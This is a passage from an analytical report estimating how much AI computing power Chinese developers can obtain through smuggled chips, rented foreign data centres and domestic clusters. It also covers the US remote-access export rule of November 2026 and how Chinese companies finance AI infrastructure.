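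Restrictions on legal sales in Southeast Asia may reduce smuggling more than prosecutions do. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia then told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, though perhaps only temporarily. Nvidia has also said it will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies their chips' location. These measures leave smugglers fewer chips to divert and make missing chips easier to notice.

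### How much could arrive each year

Smuggling has so far grown about as fast as the supply of chips. CNAS (2023) expected smugglers to bring hundreds of chips into China that year, or perhaps the low thousands. On Epoch AI's figures, the flow tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. If production of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the world made about 4.8 million H100e in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Smugglers would therefore have taken about 3% of the world's new computing power in 2024 and 4% in 2025.

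If that share held and the world's stock doubled each year, smugglers would bring in about 16 million H100e, 4% of the chips made between January 2027 and June 2030. Even at $10,000 per H100e, a fifth of the current Chinese price for B300s, these would cost $160 billion. Smugglers would also have to keep pace with world production while the United States enforced its rules more strictly. Two years of data are too few to show that the share is constant, and part of the growth in 2025 came from the H20 ban, which sent buyers to the grey market. The Financial Times found that Chinese sellers handled over $1 billion of restricted chips in the three months after the ban began.

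A forecast based on the number of chips seems more reasonable. The average smuggled chip was worth 1.7 H100e in 2025, and a B300 is worth 2.5. Smugglers will probably move on to Nvidia's next generations as well, so the estimates below assume an average of 5 H100e per chip between 2027 and 2030:

| Case | Smuggled chips a year | H100e a year: central (range) | H100e from January 2027 to June 2030: central (range) |
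|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 10,000–80,000 | 150,000 (50,000–400,000) | 0.5 million (0.2–1.4 million) |
| Unchanged | 40,000–300,000 | 500,000 (200,000–1.5 million) | 1.8 million (0.7–5.3 million) |
| Loosened | 20,000–200,000 | 300,000 (100,000–1 million) | 1.1 million (0.4–3.5 million) |

The central figure for the unchanged case assumes smugglers bring in 100,000 chips a year, about a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. Prosecutions and the halt in shipments to Southeast Asia should reduce the number of chips, but the chips will be faster, so the computing power smuggled each year stays at about its 2025 level. The high end assumes that smugglers find new sources and slightly exceed their 2025 volume.

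In the tightened case, a ban on legal sales would increase demand for smuggled chips, but stricter checks on exporters and foreign data centres would make chips harder to divert. The range is wide because nobody knows which effect would be stronger over several years. The central figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, but it involves far fewer chips.

If controls are loosened, smuggling should fall even though enforcement would probably be weaker, because Chinese companies could buy H200-class chips legally and rent better ones abroad. Epoch AI notes that Chinese demand for smuggled chips seemed to drop when Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025. Some buyers would still want Nvidia's newest chips inside China, and would have more sources for them.

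### Supplying one large cluster

If a single developer had all 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered by the end of 2025, it could do a training run of about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, more than three times the size of Grok 4's. But the chips seem to be widely scattered. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A cluster of 2,000 H100s could do only about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, a tenth of the central estimate for the largest Chinese run so far.

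Larger clusters of smuggled chips may exist. China Economic Review mentions an allegation that DeepSeek trained models on Blackwells at a site in Inner Mongolia. The servers in the Supermicro case could together support a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly smaller than Grok 4's, though prosecutors believe that several brokers distributed them. Many Chinese technology companies also fear American sanctions, so they rent restricted hardware from smaller companies instead of owning it. These smaller companies are less likely to build one very large site.

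In the unchanged case, a developer that obtained a quarter of the central total for 2027 to mid-2030 would have about 450,000 H100e, enough for a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 1% of the central American figure for 2030. Even the entire high-end total of 5.3 million H100e would support a run of only 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Large clusters suffer frequent hardware failures, and Nvidia refuses to service smuggled systems. A developer could more easily use scattered smuggled chips for experiments and inference, and keep its largest cluster of other chips free for training.

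## Training in foreign data centres and on rented cloud computers

Chinese developers can use American chips without bringing them into China. For years they could lawfully rent abroad chips that they could not lawfully buy. ChinaTalk's median estimate of the computing power they used this way at the end of 2025 was about 1 million H100e, more than a third of all the computing power available to them. In November 2026 the US government moved to close this route.

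### Why renting was lawful

American export controls traditionally applied to goods, software and technology that crossed a border. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, concluded that they did not cover computing capacity sold over a network. Under this reading, a customer who ran software on a remote machine but could not download it had not received an export. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

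In October 2023 BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly mention computing sold as a service, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips, keep them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese developer. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips in 2025, but in May of that year the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

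Some Chinese companies also bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, until BIS issued guidance against this earlier in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports a claim that they acquired hundreds of thousands of chips this way. If that is right, ChinaTalk's figure for chips abroad probably includes many that Chinese companies owned.

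### How large the practice became

By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training large models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*, which relays a Financial Times report. DeepSeek, by contrast, could train in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans. The Asia Society reached a similar conclusion in 2026, but neither account shows which models the companies trained in Southeast Asia or how many chips each run used.

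The evidence on individual clusters varies a lot in quality:

| User and site | Chips | H100e | One 90-day run at 35% utilisation (FLOP) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, through Oracle in Southeast Asia | Perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents | 625,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | Outside estimate, unconfirmed |
| ByteDance, through Aolani Cloud in Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwells | 90,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | Press report of a planned cluster, which Nvidia called legal |
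| ByteDance, in Indonesia | Over 7,000 B200s | 18,000 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Press report of a possible deal |
| INF Tech, in Jakarta | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Press report |

The first cluster matters most because it may be the largest single machine open to any Chinese developer. ByteDance has probably been the largest customer of Oracle, an American cloud company. If the estimate of 250,000 B300-equivalents is right, the cluster could perform a run of 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times as large as Grok 4's and about 34 times the central estimate for the largest Chinese run so far. The figure could reach 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the estimate uses the export rules' measure of speed and the site contains older chips. However, some of the chips may still be on order, and ByteDance needs many chips to run its apps, so it is safer to treat 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP as the most this cluster could do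 than as a sign of what ByteDance has done.

Tom's Hardware reports that the Aolani cluster would cost around $2.5 billion, although Aolani then operated only about $100 million of hardware and it was unclear who was paying for the expansion. Smaller firms, such as Shanghai's INF Tech, also used chips abroad. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta could have performed a training run about 60% the size of Doubao-pro's.

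The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new American rules would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). At about $18,000 per H100e, the price implied by the Supermicro smuggling case, that would buy 2.5 to 3.5 million H100e. Some of those chips would have gone to customers with no Chinese connection, but the forecast suggests that one more year of open access might have added about as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates China had in total at the end of 2025.

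### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the site will provide a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same restriction covers Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case.

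The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of chip speed, or 758 H100s or 223 B300s by the National Law Review's calculation. A cluster of 758 H100s could perform 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, about 4% of the central estimate for the largest Chinese run so far. Developers can't avoid the limit by spreading one job over several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work through digital links. They could still rent several small, unconnected clusters for experiments and running models, but not for a frontier training run.

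Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must also obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator also needs a licence if it later switches chips from another customer to a Chinese one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for TikTok users, unless they incorporate generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

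BIS also claims that much of this was already illegal. It now reads its October 2023 rule as covering chips in foreign data centres whose main user is a Chinese company, with a threshold of 50% of the computing power. That would probably cover a cluster built for ByteDance. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments "significant but contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators may still hesitate to challenge them, since applying for a licence would alert BIS to a cluster that it might consider unlawful.

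The rule's separate licence requirement for chips going to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil doesn't apply if the recipient has an American parent and reports its chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with exceptions for approved companies. Oracle is American-owned, so it wouldn't need the country licences, but it would still need a licence to serve ByteDance above the threshold.

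The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have chips they design made abroad. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, which cites the Financial Times.

### Refused licences, countermeasures and the Remote Access Security Act

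Case-by-case review could mean many approvals or almost none, and the best clue is how BIS has treated similar requests. It refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million AI chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). The evidence is thin, since HeadTopics is a German news aggregator and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) summarises only the requests for China itself. HeadTopics doesn't name the chip models, but 1.1 million chips would equal 1.1 million H100e if they were all H200s and 2.75 million if they were all B200s. The lower figure is slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China used abroad at the end of 2025.

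BIS would have refused these chips while approving about 880,000 H200-class chips for mainland China. One possible reason is that the companies wanted newer chips abroad than Washington would allow in China. Another is that the approved sales would bring in tariff revenue. Either way, the refusals suggest that BIS won't readily license large new clusters for Chinese companies in Southeast Asia.

China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, but these can't restore access to chips in Malaysia. Beijing can still retaliate elsewhere and try to bargain for relief. Washington could then grant licences without changing the rule, and outsiders might not learn of them for months because licensing records are normally confidential.

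Congress could make the restriction more durable. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, but it would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law. The act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the chip controls, to explicitly cover the use of controlled items over a network. BIS has achieved much of this by reinterpreting its powers, but a later administration could reverse that interpretation. The act could also cover chips inside the United States, which the November rule doesn't because they have never left the country. According to the National Law Review's interpretation, a Chinese company can still rent chips in an American data centre under the rule.

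### How far Washington can enforce the rule

Large clusters are easier to police than smuggled chips. A smuggler can hide a few servers in a warehouse, but a cluster of 250,000 B300s would draw about 500 megawatts, assuming 2 kilowatts per chip with cooling, and only a few companies in the region could be using that much. The operator also depends on American suppliers for replacement parts and its next generation of chips, so the threat of future export restrictions gives it a reason to comply.

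The rule makes suppliers do much of the checking. A chip seller must obtain the data centre's records on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The rule covers access through intermediaries and customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

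These threats had an effect within days. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, cancelled a $150 million lease of B300s. At an assumed price of $3 to $5 an hour per chip, $150 million would rent 3,400 to 5,700 B300s for a year, enough for a 90-day training run of 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot may therefore have lost a cluster big enough to train another model of K3's size. Lenders also delayed four loans worth $7.8 billion to data centres serving Chinese companies (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*), although no one had reported a cancelled loan.

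BIS also added seven companies to its export blacklist, including several Megaspeed firms and Apex, a Singapore company that obtains computing capacity for Alibaba in Southeast Asia. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* reports that Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and promised to fight it.

The controls will be harder to enforce over several years. BIS can see a cluster but not what it computes, so ByteDance could claim that chips run TikTok's recommender system while using some of them to train language models. Reporting requirements would help only if BIS could check the reports. Chinese companies could also rent through firms with hidden owners, though banks and suppliers will ask more questions about those firms as the clusters get larger. An operator that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose from future restrictions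 than one that is still expanding.

BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to ship American AI chips onward, The Decoder reports, but these permits don't show who uses the chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would help investigators find large clusters if Malaysia shares the data.

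The rule will probably stop most new frontier-scale clusters for Chinese companies as long as Washington wants it to, while smaller rentals continue. Its effect on existing clusters is less certain. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the threshold or the treatment of existing services.

### Offshore compute in 2030

The estimates below are for compute outside mainland China that Chinese developers can use in mid-2030. The last two columns assume that one developer gets a quarter of this compute in a single cluster and trains on it for 90 days at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

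| Case | Offshore compute, H100e: central (range) | One developer's cluster (H100e) | Largest run there (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 0.2 million (0.05–0.8 million) | 50,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Unchanged | 1 million (0.3–3 million) | 250,000 | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Loosened | 12 million (4–23 million) | 3 million | 8 × 10²⁷ |

In the unchanged case, BIS licenses a few existing services and refuses most new ones, while Chinese companies get some undetected access through intermediaries. The central figure is about the same as ChinaTalk's estimate for the end of 2025, because undetected access to newer chips makes up for the rented clusters that Chinese companies lose. If Washington licensed the whole ByteDance–Oracle cluster, a run of 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP would remain possible, but the chips would be about five years old by 2030 and ByteDance would probably have moved its largest runs elsewhere.

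The tightened case adds the Remote Access Security Act, routine refusal of licences and regular inspections of foreign data centres. Chinese developers would have only the foreign computing power they could hide, mostly in small clusters, so a single hidden cluster of 50,000 H100e is a generous assumption.

The high figure in the loosened case assumes that the world's stock of chips reaches 450 million H100e and that Chinese developers still use about 5% of it through foreign data centres, as they did at the end of 2025. The central figure is about half as large because the biggest American developers are expanding faster than the industry as a whole and will leave fewer chips for everyone else. The low figure is four times the 2025 level, which could happen if Beijing pressed companies to keep their spending in China.

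Even under looser export controls, rented chips would be less dependable than chips in China. The US government could order an American cloud company to cut off a Chinese customer in the middle of a training run, but it couldn't easily take back an H200 already in China. A developer planning a run for 2030 might therefore accept a smaller cluster there.

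## Money for frontier-scale clusters in China

Chinese developers also have to pay for the chips they can get. Their spending has risen very quickly in 2026 but is still a small fraction of what American companies spend. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is the best-documented example of what a large Chinese site costs.

### The cost of Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of power and 81,000 H100e in operation. That is about $79,000 per H100e. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, the site could perform 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little less than half the compute used to train Grok 4.

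Epoch AI worked this out mostly from satellite images. It measured the cooling equipment to find how much power the buildings could use, then inferred from Huawei's sales that they held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The estimate of 286 megawatts for the four AI buildings when full fits the capacities of the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use.

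*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) projects that Horinger will stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Horinger's 81,000 H100 equivalents are about 5% of the 1.5 million at Colossus 2, so it may already be further behind than Epoch AI's figure of 7% implies.

Colossus 1, xAI's earlier site in Memphis, cost an estimated $50,000 per H100e, more than a third less than Horinger. Epoch AI lists it at 200,000 H100e in February 2025, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its hardware cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per H100e. Buildings and power equipment for a 300-megawatt site would add about $3 billion, or $15,000 per H100e, at the American rate of $10 million per megawatt in ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*

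The Horinger figure is less certain than it looks. Every stage of construction comes to about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI seems to have multiplied power by a fixed rate instead of adding up what Huawei's chips cost. This produces an odd result for the next building, which Epoch AI expects to hold Ascend 950s. The building would add 37,000 H100e for $5.1 billion, or $138,000 each, while the whole site would reach 141,000 H100e for $13.3 billion by early 2028, or about $94,000 each.

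ByteDance's plans for Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, imply a lower cost. Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım* puts the upfront cost there at 160 billion yuan, or $24 billion, per gigawatt. At that rate, Horinger would cost about $50,000 per H100e, so a range of $50,000 to $79,000 per H100e seems reasonable for Huawei-based clusters.

Chinese companies save money on construction. ChinaTalk estimates that the buildings for a 400-megawatt site cost $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. The saving may be larger. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports, citing SemiAnalysis, that Envision built the first 120 megawatts of a campus in under a year, at a fifth of the American cost. But ChinaTalk's figure for China works out to $6 million per megawatt, only about a sixth of Horinger's total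 cost. Most of the rest is computing equipment, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's latest chips do 2.5 times as much work per watt as Huawei's. At Horinger's cost per megawatt, a site full of those Nvidia chips would cost about $32,000 per H100e.

### The price of 10²⁸ FLOP

A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be a tenth of the size of the central American figure for 2030. It would take 3.7 million H100e for 90 days at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.9 million in 8-bit. At 2026 prices, the whole cluster would cost roughly this much:

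| Chips | Cost per H100e | Cluster for 16-bit training | Cluster for 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, at Horinger's cost per megawatt | $79,000 | $290 billion | $150 billion |
| Ascend 910C, at the cost per megawatt in ByteDance's plan | $50,000 | $190 billion | $93 billion |
| Nvidia H200, bought legally | $37,000 | $140 billion | $69 billion |
| Nvidia's latest chips, at Horinger's cost per megawatt | $32,000 | $120 billion | $60 billion |

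The H200 figure is the $27,000 a chip reportedly quoted to Chinese buyers plus about $10,000 for buildings. It leaves out networking, so it is probably too low.

Prices should fall a lot by 2030. Epoch AI's projection of a $200 billion cluster for 10²⁹ FLOP implies that a cluster for 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $20 billion with the best American chips. If Huawei's chips still cost 2.5 times as much for the same work, a cluster built with them would cost about $50 billion. One built with imported chips one or two generations old would probably cost something in between.

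A developer can rent a cluster for a single run instead of buying one. Epoch AI estimates the cost of a run by multiplying the chip-hours it needs by a rental price, which it puts at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800. By that method, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic on H800s at 35% utilisation would cost $12 billion to $24 billion.

Developers spend much more on research computing than on their final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing costs in 2024. Its estimates for two Chinese start-ups, which had to disclose their spending when they went public, are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). At the start-ups' shares, a developer doing a $12 billion run would spend $53 billion to $98 billion on research computing. Both start-ups spent far less in the year that Epoch AI examined, $141 million at MiniMax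 and $216 million at Zhipu.

### Spending by the large companies

Only China's big internet companies could consider paying for a frontier-scale cluster. Moody's, the credit rating agency, expects capital spending by leading Chinese technology companies to rise from $65 billion in 2025 to about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Moody's expects six American companies to spend over $785 billion in 2026.

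The research firm Rhodium Group has a similar estimate, reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). It puts Chinese companies' investment in AI infrastructure at 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and about $193 billion in 2027. Data-centre investment in the United States is roughly $800 billion in 2026, less than six times the Chinese figure. The ratio has fallen from about ten in 2025, according to an earlier Rhodium estimate cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies.

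ByteDance accounts for a large part of this spending. In May it raised its 2026 capital budget by at least 25% and set aside a larger share for domestic chips (Feng 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). It later considered spending as much as $70 billion in 2026, more than double its 2025 total (The Straits Times, *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026*). The four biggest American spenders plan to invest up to $725 billion between them, an average of about $180 billion each.

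ByteDance can probably afford this. Its net profit in the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. A full year at that rate plus its new $29.6 billion loan comes to about $70 billion. It first asked banks for $20 billion, and they offered more, at a lower interest margin than on its previous foreign loan. But its net profit margin has fallen from 26% in 2023 to about 16.7%, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). It therefore couldn't keep doubling its spending every year without much more debt.

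The other large companies spend less. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan ($19 billion) in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion, and BOFIT reports that Tencent's spending almost tripled to 53 billion yuan ($8 billion) in the second quarter. Baidu is in a weaker position. Its second-quarter revenue fell 4% and it earned only 2.3 billion yuan ($340 million), according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, down from plus 170 billion a year earlier.

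The Chinese cloud companies still have room to borrow. Caixin Global (2026) reports Moody's view that they have sizeable net cash and have taken on debt cautiously. American companies have been much less cautious. Five of them raised $163 billion of net debt in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium.

### Revenue from AI

Chinese companies earn little from AI itself. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the AI revenue of six leading Chinese firms was about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, gives the figures behind it:

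| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu AI | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| Six Chinese firms | $11 billion |
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |

Annualised revenue is normally one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access to other companies. They leave out much of what the two firms earn from AI through advertising and the rest of their cloud businesses, so the 10% understates AI's value to them. Rhodium's figure of $10.7 billion for seven firms adds little independent support because it uses the same numbers for ByteDance and Alibaba. The smaller estimates are shaky too, and newmoney's *ΗΠΑ-Κίνα* puts DeepSeek at only $500 million.

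Chinese AI apps have many users, but few of them pay. ByteDance's Doubao app has about 380 million monthly users, and only about 6% of MiniMax's consumer app users paid in the first nine months of 2025. Chinese developers also give away the weights of many models, so other companies can run them and sell access for less than the developer charges. Zhipu's share of the traffic for one of its models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. According to Asia Society, Chinese customers pay readily for video generation but little for text, and foreign demand now drives growth.

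Revenue is growing fast from this low base. Zhipu's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. But OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion over about the same period, according to Epoch AI (2026), so the gap in dollars more than tripled. This matters most for start-ups such as Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which depend on investors, whereas ByteDance can pay for AI out of advertising.

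### State money and share sales

Those investors are now providing much more money. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to Rhodium. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January, and Zhipu has since begun selling $5 billion in shares and convertible bonds. Moonshot AI has reportedly filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, and DeepSeek is preparing for one.

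Divided equally, the $27 billion would give each start-up about enough to build one Horinger. Future funding depends on valuations staying high. Rhodium values DeepSeek at 163 times its annualised revenue and Moonshot AI at about 50 times, against 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. A fall in those valuations would hurt the start-ups much more than ByteDance.

The state can make up some of the difference. Rhodium estimates that state funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI. In chips and servers, state-backed investors supply 47% and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to the Asia Society.

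The best-known state programme is a five-year, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for data centres with at least 80% domestic chips, which Bloomberg reported in June 2026. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had projected the same total in January 2025. The plan comes to 400 billion yuan a year, less than half of what Rhodium expects Chinese companies to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026.

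Local governments also subsidise computing centres and their electricity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that more than 30 cities are building such centres and that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut power prices by up to half for large sites with domestic chips. The discounts save little because power is a small part of a site's cost. If electricity costs 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, powering Horinger's computing equipment costs about $90 million a year, so halving the price would save less than 1% of the site's construction cost each year.

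The condition attached to state support may matter more. Tao reports that data centres receiving government money must use only domestic chips, and that some must replace foreign chips in unfinished projects. State money therefore adds to demand for the scarcest chips, and would help little in buying Nvidia chips if Washington allowed more sales.

### Where money would bind before chips

In the tightened and unchanged cases, developers would run out of chips before they ran out of money. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). These chips equal only about 80,000 H100e and would cost around $6 billion at Horinger's rate, but they are half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

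ByteDance's plan for Ulanqab is an even clearer example. The company has held preliminary talks about 5 to 6 gigawatts there, for delivery in early 2028, at a cost of 800 to 960 billion yuan ($120 billion to $143 billion). With chips that use as much power per H100e as Horinger's, the site would hold 2.4 to 2.9 million H100e. Huawei will make about 400,000 H100e with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2027 and just under 1 million in 2028, for all its customers. ByteDance may never build the whole site, but it is evidently prepared to pay for more chips than Chinese factories can make.

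Under unchanged controls, money could become tight only late in the decade. In the optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 10 to 13 million H100e by mid-2030. At $50,000 each, these would cost $500 billion to $650 billion. Spending at Rhodium's 2027 level for three and a half years would total about $675 billion, just enough to buy them, and falling prices would make the chips easier to afford.

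In the loosened case, money would probably be the first constraint. Importing 2.5 million H200s a year would cost over $90 billion, including the buildings to house them, which is nearly half of what Rhodium expects Chinese companies to invest in 2027. Renting 12 million H100e abroad, the central figure for offshore compute in that case, would cost another $158 billion a year at $1.50 an hour. Rental prices will fall by 2030, but even at 50 cents an hour, renting them would cost over $50 billion a year.

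A start-up would struggle to pay for even a tenth of that offshore compute, so access to better chips would help it less than it would help ByteDance. If ByteDance spent a whole year's $70 billion on one cluster of H200s at 2026 prices, it could do a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. The $200 billion cluster for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would cost nearly three years of ByteDance's spending at the 2026 rate, and one built with older chips would cost more. To pay for a cluster of that size, ByteDance would need several more years of rapid growth, or partners willing to share the cost.

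## Whether Chinese developers would attempt the largest possible run

The chips a Chinese developer can get and pay for limit the size of its training runs, but it may choose to make them smaller than that limit. At the central estimate, the largest Chinese run so far would have needed only 0.7% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted at the end of 2025. The rest belonged to other companies, served users, ran experiments or were in clusters that could not work together.

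### Dividing the chips among companies

Nobody publishes a breakdown of Chinese compute by company. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its data on chip owners assigns all Huawei Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group. Spending is a rough substitute. ByteDance considered investing up to $70 billion in 2026, about half of the $139 billion that Rhodium expects Chinese companies to put into AI infrastructure. Its share of new AI compute is probably closer to a quarter, because $70 billion was the most it considered and a company-wide budget covers much besides AI.

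DeepSeek has far less computing power. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports that leaked minutes of a 2026 meeting between investors and the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put its computing power at about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. If the figure is right, the company had 0.7% of the national total, and using all its chips for 90 days at 35% utilisation would give a run of 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

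Liang also complained that China has too many companies building foundation models, while the United States has perhaps three. He expects three or four Chinese companies to remain, according to a translation of the unverified transcript in The Lowdown (2026). If he is right, each could get a larger share of the country's chips.

### Serving users

Inference uses much of each company's computing power. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that daily demand already used "the vast majority of our compute" (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). AI agents have since increased how many tokens users consume (China Daily, *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power*, 2026). An official at a Chinese government research centre expects inference to take 85% of the country's AI compute by 2030 (24 Chasa, *Китай ще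 увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, 2026).

A company that trains frontier models would probably keep more than 15% of its computing power for research, since the official's figure also covers thousands of businesses that only run models. DeepSeek may be able to keep more than half. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei allocated it 16,000 Ascend 950s, or about 8,000 H100e. Tech Buzz China estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. Those 16,000 chips could process 3 to 5 trillion a day with DeepSeek's large V4 Pro model, or 11 to 17 trillion if most requests went to the smaller V4 Flash.

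If DeepSeek's 20,000 H100e include those chips, 40% of its compute could serve most of its paying customers. But the estimate leaves out DeepSeek's free chat app, and DeepSeek is unusual in caring little about consumers. Liang told investors that the company had considered closing its consumer products. ByteDance can't close its hugely popular Doubao app.

### Experiments and the final run

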